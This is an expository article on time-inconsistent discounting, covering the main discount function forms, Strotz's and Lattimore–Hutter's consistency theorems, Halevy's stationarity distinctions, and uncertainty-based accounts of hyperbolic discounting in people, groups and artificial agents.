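# Time-inconsistent discounting, precommitment and self-modification of time preference

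## Discount functions and how they are measured

Most people care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, and economists call this discounting the future. Discounting is time-inconsistent when it leads an agent (a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program that chooses among options) to abandon its own plans even though nothing unexpected has happened. A standard example is a smoker who decides on Monday to quit on Friday but, when Friday comes, would rather quit the following Friday. Such an agent can plan around what it will want later, or it can precommit, which means acting now to remove or penalise options that its later self would choose. An agent with enough control over its own mind or program could also change the way it discounts, which is called self-modification of time preference. Economists have studied the first two responses since the 1950s. Philosophers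 also ask whether one way of discounting is more rational than the others, or whether it is more rational not to discount at all.

Work on this topic commonly describes an agent's time preferences with a discount function, D(t), which is the weight the agent gives to a benefit t days away. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each day's utility (a number for how good that day's outcome is when it arrives) by that day's weight and adds up the results. If D(0) = 1 and D(10) = 0.5, a plan that yields 10 units of utility today and 20 in ten days is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

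By convention D(0) = 1, so a benefit available now counts in full. The convention doesn't affect choice, which depends only on the ratios between weights. If an agent tripled every weight, the value of every plan would triple too, and the best plan would still be the best. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state this formally in *Time Consistent Discounting* for agents that choose step by step. The ratio between two weights sets the rate at which the agent trades benefits between those dates. An agent that gives tomorrow a weight of 0.8 and next week a weight of 0.4 will give up one unit tomorrow for anything over two units next week, and it would do the same if the weights were 8 and 4.

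### Four forms and their rates

Four forms of discount function come up again and again.

Exponential discounting, D(t) = δ^t, takes the same proportion off for every further day of waiting. Computer scientists call it geometric.

Hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's value by a large proportion for each of the first days of delay and by a smaller proportion for each later day. The standard formula is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and a larger k means steeper initial discounting. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the field by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), credits this formula to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur. George Ainslie had earlier suggested the simpler 1/t. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec later proposed a family of curves, 1/(1 + kt)^(γ/k), which approaches the exponential curve as k approaches zero.

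Quasi-hyperbolic discounting applies one extra penalty, β, to everything that is not immediate and is otherwise exponential, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces it to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak on how one generation weighs the next. David Laibson applied it to a single person's choices in 1997 and named it. Economists very often use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean this form, which is easier to calculate with but is not a hyperbola.

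An agent with a constant horizon gives full weight to everything less than H days away and no weight to anything later. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead.

The table gives the weights for one illustrative setting of each form: δ = 0.97 for the exponential agent, k = 0.1 for the hyperbolic one, β = 0.7 with δ = 0.97 for the quasi-hyperbolic one, and a horizon of 30 days.

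| Form | Now | 1 day | 2 days | 10 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.737 | 0.048 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 | 0.679 | 0.659 | 0.516 | 0.033 |
| Constant horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The discount rate, r(t) = −D′(t)/D(t), measures how fast the weight is falling at delay t, as a proportion of the remaining weight. In this literature, "patience" means a low discount rate. The exponential agent's rate is −ln δ, about 3 percent a day, at every delay. Differentiating the hyperbolic formula gives r(t) = k/(1 + kt), so the rate for the hyperbolic agent in the table falls from 10 percent a day at zero delay to 5 percent at ten days and less than 1 percent by day 100.

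The other two forms have jumps, and the derivative can't measure the discount rate at those points. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) give a discrete-time version of the rate in *Measuring Time Preferences*, −ln[D(t+1)/D(t)]. By that measure, the quasi-hyperbolic agent discounts at 39 percent over the first day and at 3 percent over every later day. The agent with a constant horizon discounts at zero each day until the step that crosses the horizon, where the weight drops to zero and the rate is infinite.

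Which of these agents is the most patient therefore depends on the delay. The hyperbolic agent is less patient than the exponential one about next week but more patient about next season; their discount rates cross at a delay of about 23 days. Rasmusen makes the same point about the quasi-hyperbolic form, and adds that a person can be extremely impatient and still discount at a constant rate.

### Distance from now and date on the calendar

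The lists so far have covered only waits, but an agent might also care about a particular date. The economist Strotz (1955) distinguished the two in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, using the example of drinking champagne next September 26. The weight he gives to it may depend on how far off that day is, or on its being his birthday. A weight based on distance will change, and probably rise, as the day approaches, while one based only on the birthday will stay the same. Strotz thought earlier writers had overlooked this difference because their theories held the present date fixed, and it matters only when that date moves.

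A sliding discount function weights each date by its delay from the present. At time s the agent gives date t the weight D(t − s), and tomorrow it will apply the same function to delays counted from tomorrow. A fixed-origin discount function measures time from a fixed date 0, so the agent gives date t the weight D(t) whatever today's date is.

On day 0, the hyperbolic agent from the table gives day 10 a weight of 0.500 and day 11 a weight of 0.476, so a benefit on day 11 counts for 95 percent of the same benefit on day 10. If the function slides, the weights become 1 and 0.909 when day 10 arrives, and the later benefit counts for only 91 percent of the earlier one. This shift is how a preference reversal comes about, in which the agent favours the larger, later reward from a distance and the smaller, sooner one close up. If the origin is fixed at day 0, neither the weights nor their ratio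 changes.

A horizon can also either move forward with the agent or stay at a set date. An agent that always cares about only the next 30 days has the constant horizon in the table. An agent that cares about everything before a set date and nothing after it has what Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed lifetime. If that date is 30 days away, the two agents have the same weights on the first day but different weights on the second, because the first agent's horizon has moved forward a day. Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent with any list of weights never changes its plans if it permanently keeps the weight it first gave each date.

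One consequence surprises people. You cannot tell from the shape of an agent's weights on a single day whether it will be time-inconsistent. Rasmusen illustrates this with a table of weights that follow a hyperbola exactly and belong equally well to someone who has attached them to calendar years. He might plan for his eight-year-old daughter, he says, with a rate of 10 percent for each year up to 2015 and 5 percent for the ten years after, because he expects her to become less impatient. The rate varies, but it belongs to the years, and he will be as content with the plan in 2014 as he was in 2008. (Rasmusen calls all calendar-based weighting "exponential". The usual sense, a constant rate, is narrower.)

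With a constant rate, the distinction disappears. Sliding an exponential function forward from day 0 to day s changes the weight on date t from δ^t to δ^(t−s). This divides every weight by δ^s, which leaves their ratios unchanged, and only the ratios matter. Strotz proved that no other sliding function has this property.

### Samuelson's arbitrary assumption

In 1937, in the five-page article that introduced the exponential formula to economics, Paul Samuelson noted in an aside that with a constant discount rate his results would be the same whether the individual discounted from the beginning of the period or always from the existing point of time. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues convincingly that Samuelson was trying to measure utility, not to write a theory of choice over time. He wanted to say how much better one income is than another,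 not merely that it is better. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money, earns interest on whatever is unspent, and spreads the spending over a period. If the observer knows how the person discounts, the observer can infer the shape of the utility function from the pattern of spending. This required a discount rate, and Samuelson took a constant one "for simplicity".

Samuelson wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of utilities discounted at a constant rate. His remark applies to adding up separate moments as well as to the constant rate. He also disclaimed any connection between his formula and welfare. Economists still adopted it, both to describe behaviour and to advise governments. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest, not to any evidence that people behave that way.

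### Pure time preference and everything else

If someone would rather have $100 today than $110 in a year, we can infer little about D(t) from that preference alone, since there are many reasons to prefer money now. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence and "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. Philosophers call the second pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. A clean test would check whether the person still wants the benefit sooner when they are certain to receive it later, will be just as well off then, and will enjoy it just as much.

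Real choices between earlier and later rewards rarely reflect pure time preference alone. A promised reward may never come, or the person may die first. Inflation reduces what $110 will buy. Someone who expects to be richer next year will get less out of an extra $110 then, because the same sum benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Each of these can make a person look more impatient than they are. Risk is a particular problem, because an agent unsure how large a risk it faces can have exactly hyperbolic discount weights with no pure time preference.

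In the usual experiment, researchers ask people which sooner and later sums they would value equally, then calculate the discount rate that makes the two equal. By this method, someone indifferent between 100 units now and 120 in a year has a discount rate of 20 percent. In the best-known example, reported by Frederick and colleagues, Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much money they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

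Researchers have repeatedly found that discount rates fall as the delay grows. This is the main empirical reason for taking hyperbolic functions seriously, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. When Frederick and colleagues plotted the studies against the length of the delay, the fall in the rate came entirely from studies of a year or less. In 2001, Daniel Read asked people about a 24-month wait and about the three eight-month waits that make it up. The rates for the three shorter waits were about equal and did not decline, but together they implied more discounting than people applied to the full 24 months. Read's interpretation was that people discount more when they consider time in smaller pieces, and that this is why short delays produce high rates.

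Measured discount rates also depend on the amount of money. Thaler's respondents needed $60 in a year to match $15 now, a rate of 139 percent, but only $4,000 to match $3,000, a rate of 29 percent. If people value money in proportion to its amount, no single discount function can produce both answers. When Gretchen Chapman measured how much people valued different sums and corrected for it, the rates were substantially lower and much of the gap between small and large amounts disappeared. Certainty also affects these choices. In a Dutch experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82 percent of people preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month, but only 39 percent did when each sum had a 50 percent chance of being paid. Some of the preference for immediate money therefore seems to be a preference for certainty.

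A more basic difficulty is that subjects choose between sums of money, which they can save or borrow, so the date a payment arrives need not be the date they benefit from it. Anyone with access to a bank should take whichever sum is worth more at the market interest rate, and their choices would then reflect that rate instead of their time preference. But people do not choose this way. In the 1990s the United States offered more than 60,000 departing servicemen either a lump sum or an annuity that was worth more to anyone with a discount rate below about 17.5 percent. Interest rates stood at 7 percent, yet over half the officers and over 90 percent of the enlisted men took the lump sum. Something other than the market interest rate therefore drives such choices, but it could be distrust, debt or confusion as easily as time preference.

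Cohen and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the 222 empirical papers they collected relied on money payments, which they consider poorly suited to measuring discounting. They prefer choices between goods consumed immediately on receipt, such as one spoonful of ice cream now or two on a later date, or between amounts of work on different dates. Measured discount rates predict behaviour outside the laboratory, but they almost always explain less than 5 percent of the differences in that behaviour between people. An estimated k or β therefore summarises how someone answered a certain kind of question, and it would be rash to read it as a fixed trait.

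Most of these studies also question people only once. A subject may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Researchers usually infer that the subject would switch to the $100 if asked again in 30 days. As Frederick and colleagues note, this inference assumes that the person will apply the same discount weights, counted from the new present (a sliding discount function). Answers from a single day cannot confirm this assumption.

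## When a plan survives the passage of time

Suppose an agent discounts by D(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in days. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units of utility immediately and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3, so it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, and it hopes to wait. On Tuesday the 16 counts in full while the 30, still a day away, is worth 15, so the agent takes the 16. It has learned nothing new, and the sizes and dates of the rewards have not changed. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, use this example, with sums of money, to warn theorists of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) against assuming that a rational machine would keep to its plans.

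The reversal happens because the relative weight the agent gives the two days changes overnight. On Monday the weights are 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, so the agent plans to wait if Wednesday's reward is more than one and a half times Tuesday's. On Tuesday the weights are 1 and 1/2, so Wednesday's reward has to be more than twice as large. If Tuesday's reward is 16, the agent will plan to wait and then change its mind for any Wednesday reward between 24 and 32.

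An exponential agent never reverses its preference this way. On Monday it prefers to wait if 30δ² is greater than 16δ, and on Tuesday if 30δ is greater than 16. Dividing the Monday condition by δ gives the Tuesday condition, so the two always agree. The agent prefers to wait on both days if δ is above 8/15 (about 0.53), and prefers the 16 on both days if δ is lower. Different rewards would change this cutoff, but the agent's preferences on the two days would still agree.

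### Strotz's condition

The example involves one choice between two rewards, but Strotz's argument covers a whole schedule of consumption. He imagined a person with a fixed stock to use up between date 0 and date T. The stock earns no interest, nothing is uncertain, and the person can revise the schedule at any time. At each date, the person discounts future consumption according to how far away it is from that date.

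Consider the best schedule as the person sees it at date 0. If one more unit would add more discounted utility on some date than on the others, the person could gain by moving consumption to that date. Under the best schedule no such move helps, so the discounted value of one more unit is the same on every date:

D(t) · u′(t) = constant

Here u′(t) is the marginal utility on date t, the extra utility from one more unit consumed then. As D(t) falls, u′(t) has to rise in proportion, so it must grow at the discount rate, r(t). An extra unit adds more utility when consumption is lower, so a higher discount rate makes planned consumption fall faster.

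Suppose the person reconsiders at a later date τ, having followed the schedule so far. Date t is now only t − τ away, so by the same reasoning, the best schedule from here on has marginal utility growing at the rate r(t − τ) on date t. The original schedule has it growing at r(t), so it is still the best one only if r(t − τ) = r(t). For the plan to survive reconsideration at every moment, this must be true for every date t and every τ up to t. Setting τ = t gives r(t) = r(0), so the discount rate is the same at every delay. In Strotz's terms, the logarithm of the discount function must have a constant slope, which makes the function exponential. He called this the harmony case. In 1956, he wrote, such a person gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance as in 1957, and so divides consumption between them the same way in either year.

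Suppose, for example, that utility is the logarithm of consumption, so the best schedule divides the stock in proportion to the discount weights. An agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and 66 units to consume over three days plans on 36 for Monday, 18 for Tuesday and 12 for Wednesday. On Tuesday it has 30 units left and weights of 1 and 1/2, so it now wants to consume 20 that day and 10 on Wednesday. An exponential agent with δ = 1/2 and 70 units plans on 40, 20 and 10. On Tuesday it also has 30 units left, and it still wants to divide them into 20 and 10.

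Strotz showed that the result holds beyond this simple set-up. Utility can depend on many activities, on past consumption or on how fast consumption is changing, and the person can face constraints of any complexity, as long as the present date enters the problem only by shifting the discount function in time. The ranking of plans then stays the same from one date to the next only if the new discount function is a positive multiple of the old one, so the function must again be exponential.

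Inconsistency can also lead to underspending. Strotz noted that a person whose discount weights rose with delay would be a miser who kept saving for a purchase and putting it off. Rasmusen describes a similar person who always cares little about the present year and a lot about later ones. In 2010 this person wants to consume a great deal in 2015, but in 2015 prefers to defer it.

Access to a bank does not make an agent consistent either. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. Strotz had already warned against confusing this with his condition. A consumer who can borrow adjusts spending until the trade-off between dates matches the interest rate, but that trade-off depends on both marginal utility and the discount function. If the 16 and the 30 were dollars, the agent in the example could take the 30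 and borrow against it on Tuesday at any ordinary interest rate, but it would still spend more on Tuesday than it had planned.

### Weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter do not assume that the discount function slides. Their agent has a separate list of weights at each step, where w_k(t) is the weight it gives at step k to a reward that arrives at step t. Special cases are a sliding function, where w_k(t) = D(t − k), and a fixed-origin function, where w_k(t) = D(t). The agent chooses an action at each step, and its environment can be random. A policy is a rule that picks an action after any possible history.

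They call a set of lists time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the policies that are best by one age's weights are also best by any other age's. (The comparison covers only steps that both ages still have ahead of them.) Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k · w_1(t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, each later list is the first list with the past entries dropped and the remaining ones multiplied by a single number.

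One direction of the proof is quick, because rescaling all the weights leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter use a choice between two rewards. Suppose the agent's first list gives one date a weight of 0.8 and a later date a weight of 0.4, and the agent can have 0.5 on the earlier date or 1 on the later one. Both are worth 0.4, so it is indifferent. A time-consistent agent must still be indifferent at age k, so its weight for the earlier date must still be twice its weight for the later one. If the weights at age k were instead 0.9 and 0.6, the agent would value the two rewards at 0.45 and 0.6 and prefer the later one. Raising the earlier reward slightly, to 0.51, would then make the agent choose it by the first list and reject it by the later list, which is a preference reversal.

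The same test works for any two dates, so consistency preserves the ratio between every pair of weights. Every weight must therefore change by the same factor. If the weight for date 6 has doubled, for example, the weight for date 7 must have doubled too. A date with zero weight at the start must keep zero weight.

Strotz's result follows from comparing the agent's first two ages. If the function slides, the agent's weight for a reward n steps away is D(n) at every age. A reward that is n steps away at the second age was n + 1 steps away at the first, so the theorem requires D(n) = α · D(n + 1) for every n. Each weight is therefore 1/α times the one before it. Since D(0) = 1, D(n) = (1/α)ⁿ, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α.

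Writers often omit the condition that the function slides. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), which concerns how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, describes exponential discounting as the only temporally consistent form. That is true of sliding functions but not in general. An agent that always keeps its first list has every α_k equal to 1, so every fixed-origin function is time-consistent, even if its weights fall quickly and then slowly, rise, or are zero on some days. The agent in the Monday example would also be consistent if it kept counting from Monday. On Tuesday it would still value the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it would wait.

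Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, a later version of the paper, add a useful case called power discounting. The weight on step t is t^(−β), with β greater than 1 and t counted from the start of the agent's life. If β = 2, at age 10 the agent gives a reward ten steps ahead a quarter of the weight of an immediate one, and at age 100 it gives such a reward 83 percent. The agent looks further ahead as it ages but never revises a plan. Lattimore and Hutter see a practical use for this in agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that discounts exponentially stops exploring at some point, because the benefits of what it would learn come too far in the future, while an agent whose horizon keeps growing can have reason to continue.

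The theorem also holds in continuous time. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves a version in which the weight and the utility need not be separate factors, so the discount rate may depend on how much the person consumes. Preferences are consistent exactly when the discount rate at a given future date does not depend on when the person decides.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

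If so many discount functions are consistent, it may seem odd that economists link consistency so closely with a constant rate. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, explains the link by separating three properties. They are easiest to see as three questions put to the agent from the earlier example:

- On Monday, would you take 16 now or 30 on Tuesday?
- On Monday, would you choose 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday?
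- On Tuesday, would you take 16 now or 30 on Wednesday?

Stationarity means that, on any one day, shifting two dated rewards by the same amount of time does not change how an agent ranks them. A stationary agent gives the same answer to both Monday questions. Time invariance means that the agent ranks rewards at given delays the same way whatever day it is, so its answer to "now or tomorrow" is the same on Monday and Tuesday. An agent with a sliding discount function is time-invariant. Time consistency means that the agent ranks two rewards on fixed dates the same way whenever it compares them, so on Tuesday it makes the choice it wanted on Monday.

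The table gives the answers of four agents.

| Agent | Monday: 16 now or 30 on Tuesday | Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday: 16 now or 30 on Wednesday | Which properties hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 30 | All three |
| 1/(1 + t), sliding | 16 | 30 | 16 | Time invariance |
| 1/(1 + t), counted from Monday | 16 | 30 | 30 | Time consistency |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday | 30 | 30 | 16 | Stationarity |

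No agent in the table has exactly two of the properties, because any two imply the third. Each property means that two of the three questions have the same answer, so if two properties hold, all three answers are the same.

Halevy's proof applies this reasoning to every pair of rewards and dates. Suppose that preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and that today the agent prefers X in three days to Y in five. Time invariance means that tomorrow it will still prefer X in three days to Y in five, counting from then. Stationarity means that tomorrow's ranking stays the same if both rewards arrive a day sooner, in two days and four. Those are the original dates, so the agent is time-consistent. The other two cases work the same way. Millner and Heal's *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018) extends the result from single rewards to whole streams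 of consumption.

So for a time-invariant agent, consistency and stationarity are equivalent. Most economists have assumed time invariance without saying so when they infer from one day's answers that a person will abandon plans. Without that assumption, a person with non-stationary preferences may keep to a plan, and a person with stationary preferences may abandon one. In Halevy's experiments, about half of the people who made inconsistent choices over time had stationary preferences. Tjalling Koopmans introduced stationarity in 1960 as part of a justification for the exponential formula. Millner and Heal quote his warning that his postulates "are concerned with only one ordering", the one that guides present decisions.

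In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds time consistency plausible as a requirement of reason, but stationarity not plausible at all. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but not on consecutive days. You had none yesterday, and you know you will have some in nine days. You may well want wine today and not want it in ten days. Your preferences are not stationary, but they are time-consistent, because when day ten comes you will still not want wine. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, which the wine drinker reasonably violates, even though invariance looks harmless because it seems to mean only that your basic tastes do not change.

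Schwarz answers that invariance fails, even though the drinker's tastes are stable. The appeal of "wine today" depends on whether the drinker had wine yesterday, and Halevy's definition leaves out what comes before and after. If preferences range over whole histories, including the past, then consistency and invariance no longer imply stationarity. This does not refute Halevy's proof, but it limits what a failure of invariance can show. If someone's choice between now and tomorrow changes from one week to the next, their attitude to time may have changed, or they may just have had wine the night before.

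Groups face the same three-way choice even when each member is consistent. Two partners with an equal say in joint decisions might have annual discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Their joint weight on a benefit is then 0.70 after one year and 0.53 after two, so it falls by 30 percent in the first year and 24 percent in the second. The joint discount rate falls with delay, although neither partner's does, so their joint preferences are not stationary. If they have an equal say every year, those preferences are time-invariant and the partners will go back on their plans.

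Millner and Heal show that such a couple can be consistent only if each partner's say changes over time in proportion to that partner's own discount weights. After a year the patient partner would have 64 percent of the say, and after ten years 99.7 percent. This need not mean that the patient partner is taking over, because the couple would make the same choices if they always gave equal weight to each partner's lifetime utility, discounted from the start. The impatient partner prefers to have most of the benefit early. Since each partner alone is both consistent and time-invariant, their individual choices don't show which property the couple should give up. Millner and Heal favour giving up time invariance within a group, though they find time invariance more plausible when the decision passes from one generation to the next.

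### How much a small inconsistency can cost

Time inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a constant horizon of two steps, which cares only about the present step and the next. At each step it can either stop and collect a reward or carry on. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent prefers 2/3 a step later to 1/2 now, so it carries on, intending to stop next time. At the second step it carries on again, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent does stop, because sooner or later the gain from waiting is smaller than the loss from discounting. Game-playing programs with a constant horizon seldom fail this badly, and Lattimore and Hutter suppose that this is because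 few games have rewards arranged in this way.

They also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent cannot go far wrong. They measure the damage as regret. This is the value, by the agent's first list of weights, of the best plan available at the start, minus the value by those same weights of what the agent will actually do. They assume that at every step it follows whichever plan looks best at that moment. (An agent that foresees its changes of mind can instead treat its later selves as other players in a game.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ(j, k) be the distance between the lists at ages j and k, found by adding up the differences between their weights for every date that is still ahead at both ages. Then

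regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, T) + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(T − 1, T),

where T is the first step at which the original plan has no more than ε of its expected value still to come.

If the lists are identical, the distances and the regret are both zero. Small differences, such as rounding errors in a computer's weights, do little harm. If each day's list differs from the next by a total of 0.001, and almost nothing of value remains after 100 days, the regret is at most about 0.2, a fifth of the largest reward available on a single day. Since rescaling a list changes no choices, anyone applying the bound should first put the lists on a common scale. Otherwise a consistent exponential agent that resets today's weight to 1 each morning would appear to have changed.

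The bound also covers an agent that discounts exponentially but plans only a fixed distance ahead, as many programs do. The only change in its list each day is the addition of one new date. With δ = 0.97 and a 200-day horizon, the bound is about 0.15, compared with about 33 for collecting the largest reward every day. With a 30-day horizon, the bound is about 16 out of a possible 20, so it guarantees almost nothing.

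Lattimore and Hutter show that in general the bound cannot be much tighter. Their example is an agent that gives no weight to today and equal weight to every day from tomorrow until a deadline. It can start collecting a daily reward on any day, and the reward is very slightly better the longer it waits. Since it never cares about today's reward, it always prefers to start tomorrow. With a deadline 100 days away, it plans on nearly a hundred rewards but collects only one. Its regret is close to the bound, even though each day's list of weights differs from the next day's in only one entry.

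## Changed preferences, new information and noise

People whose answers on a single day look hyperbolic may not have a sliding discount function. They may instead doubt that a delayed reward will arrive, or be unable to judge what a distant reward will be like. Either can produce weights that follow a hyperbola exactly, even in someone who does not care about time itself.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

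Rewards sometimes disappear before anyone collects them, as when crows eat the berries or a debtor goes bankrupt. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per day that this happens to a reward that is still there. An agent that knows the value of λ and knows that it is constant discounts exponentially, giving a reward t days away the weight e^(−λt), the probability that the reward will last that long. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that knows λ is constant but doesn't know its value.

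Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that it thinks small hazard rates more likely than large ones. Its weight for a delay t is the probability of survival, averaged over those beliefs:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

An agent with no pure time preference can still discount along the standard hyperbola if it is uncertain about the hazard rate. The weight on a delayed reward falls quickly at first because the hazard rate may be high. A reward that lasts a long time probably faces a low hazard rate, so each later day adds less risk.

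Now suppose s days pass and the reward is still there. Survival is evidence against a high hazard rate, so the agent multiplies its old belief in each λ by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long if λ is the true rate. The result is another exponential distribution, with a lower mean, k/(1 + ks). Putting this mean in place of k gives the new weight for a further delay t:

1/(1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)) = D(s + t)/D(s)

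The new weights are the original weights for the same dates, all divided by the same number, D(s). That is the condition for time consistency in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, so the agent never reverses a plan.

With k = 1, the agent has the same weights on Monday as the agent that planned to wait for 30 on Wednesday but took 16 on Tuesday, so it makes the same plan. If the rewards are still on offer on Tuesday, its expected hazard rate has halved. It then gives Wednesday a weight of 2/3, values the 30 at 20, and waits. The other agent doesn't take into account that the rewards lasted through Monday, so it still gives a one-day delay a weight of 1/2.

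Sozou's agent also grows more patient as it survives. If k = 0.1, it gives a reward ten days away a weight of 0.50 at the start, 0.67 after ten days and 0.91 after 90 days. Its plans do not change, because its initial weights already reflected this later patience. On day 0, it gave a reward on day 100 a weight 91 percent as large as that of the same reward on day 90.

The result does not depend on the exponential distribution. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will keep to its plans however the hazard changes over time, as long as its pure time preference is exponential. The weight for date t is δ^t times the probability that the reward survives to t. After s days the agent divides every weight by δ^s and by the probability that the reward survived to s, which leaves the ratios unchanged. Its discount rate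 falls with delay exactly when the hazard rate it expects does. If its beliefs about the hazard rate follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential, the risk alone gives the weights that Loewenstein and Prelec proposed, 1/(1 + kt)^(γ/k).

One of Halevy's examples accounts for the quasi-hyperbolic form too. The agent thinks there is a chance r that a promise of future rewards is dishonest. Its weights are then 1, (1 − r)δ, (1 − r)δ² and so on, so 1 − r takes the place of β. With r = 0.3 and δ = 0.97, tomorrow has a weight of 0.679. When the first promised reward arrives, though, the agent learns that the promise was honest and gives the next day a weight of 0.97, whereas an agent with a real β of 0.7 would still give it 0.679.

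Death is a harder case than broken promises because an adult's risk of dying rises with age. Halevy shows that people who do not know how frail they are could still discount distant years at a lower rate, if what they learn by surviving outweighs the effect of ageing. If their beliefs about their frailty follow an exponential distribution, this requires that they initially expect an annual risk of death greater than the rate at which that risk grows. Adult death rates grow by about 9 percent a year, doubling roughly every eight years, and healthy young adults do not expect a 9 percent chance of dying this year.

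Uncertainty can make falling discount rates time-consistent only if it is about something that time reveals. Martin Weitzman used the same kind of average in 2001 for a government unsure which constant discount rate to apply to public projects, and concluded that the rate should fall with the horizon. As Halevy notes, Omar Azfar had pointed out that such a decision maker is time-inconsistent. It learns nothing about the right rate by waiting, so it starts each year with the same falling schedule of rates.

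### Reversals that make sense

An unknown hazard rate can explain why people answer hyperbolically on a single day, but it can't explain why they change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin show this in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* with an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 than an eight-hour one on April 15. As April 1 approaches, they want to put it off. Suppose the return carries an unknown chance of becoming unnecessary, perhaps because a relative will do it. If the relative has not offered by the end of March, that chance looks smaller, which is no reason to delay. Dasgupta and Maskin say the taxpayer should be more determined to keep to April 1. By the formula above, she should be as determined as before, since the ratio between the two dates' weights never changes.

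Their explanation is that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. Sozou compares a decision about near rewards with a separate decision about distant ones, while the tax example compares a single decision at two different times. The difference matters because an agent that updates its beliefs about one promise may start over with the next. If strangers make it a new offer each week, it will be equally wary each time, and someone who saw only those answers would think it had a sliding discount function.

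Dasgupta and Maskin then describe a kind of uncertainty that does lead to reversals. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush, which should ripen in ten days, or a richer blackberry bush, which should ripen in thirty. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries 18, crows take each crop at a hazard rate of 5 percent a day, and the chance of early ripening is 20 percent for the raspberries and 60 percent for the blackberries, spread evenly over the wait. On day 0 the raspberries have an expected value of 6.4 and the blackberries 7.2, so the bird prefers the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened early by day 10, the raspberries are ready and worth 10, while the blackberries have an expected value of only 9. The bird now rightly prefers the raspberries, because the chance that the blackberries would ripen in the first ten days has passed.

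Evolution may have given animals and people urges that suit situations where the dates of rewards are uncertain. When the dates are fixed, as in a laboratory, the same urges would make someone switch between rewards for no good reason. A preference that began as a sensible response to uncertainty could therefore produce real time inconsistency.

### Noisy foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that does not discount at all but can't see the future clearly. When it imagines a future event, it gets an estimate, x, equal to the event's true utility plus a random error. The variance of the error (a measure of its typical size) is σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also knows that events of this kind have an average utility of μ and vary around it with variance v. The best use of both pieces of information is to move the estimate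 part of the way towards the average:

best estimate = μ + D(t)(x − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v

If the average is zero, the agent's best estimate of an event worth u is, on average, D(t)u. The agent is right to give less weight to a blurred impression, but an observer would take it for a hyperbolic discounter. The curve is a hyperbola because the variance grows linearly. Exponential discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

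Such agents do reverse their preferences. Take α = 0.1 and μ = 0, with a reward worth 10 on day 30 and another worth 15 on day 40. On day 0 the average agent estimates their values at 2.5 and 3, so most agents choose the later one. On day 30 they can see that the earlier reward is worth 10, but they estimate the later one at 7.5 on average, so most choose the earlier one. Yet none would want to bind themselves on day 0, because each expects its later self to have the same aims and better information.

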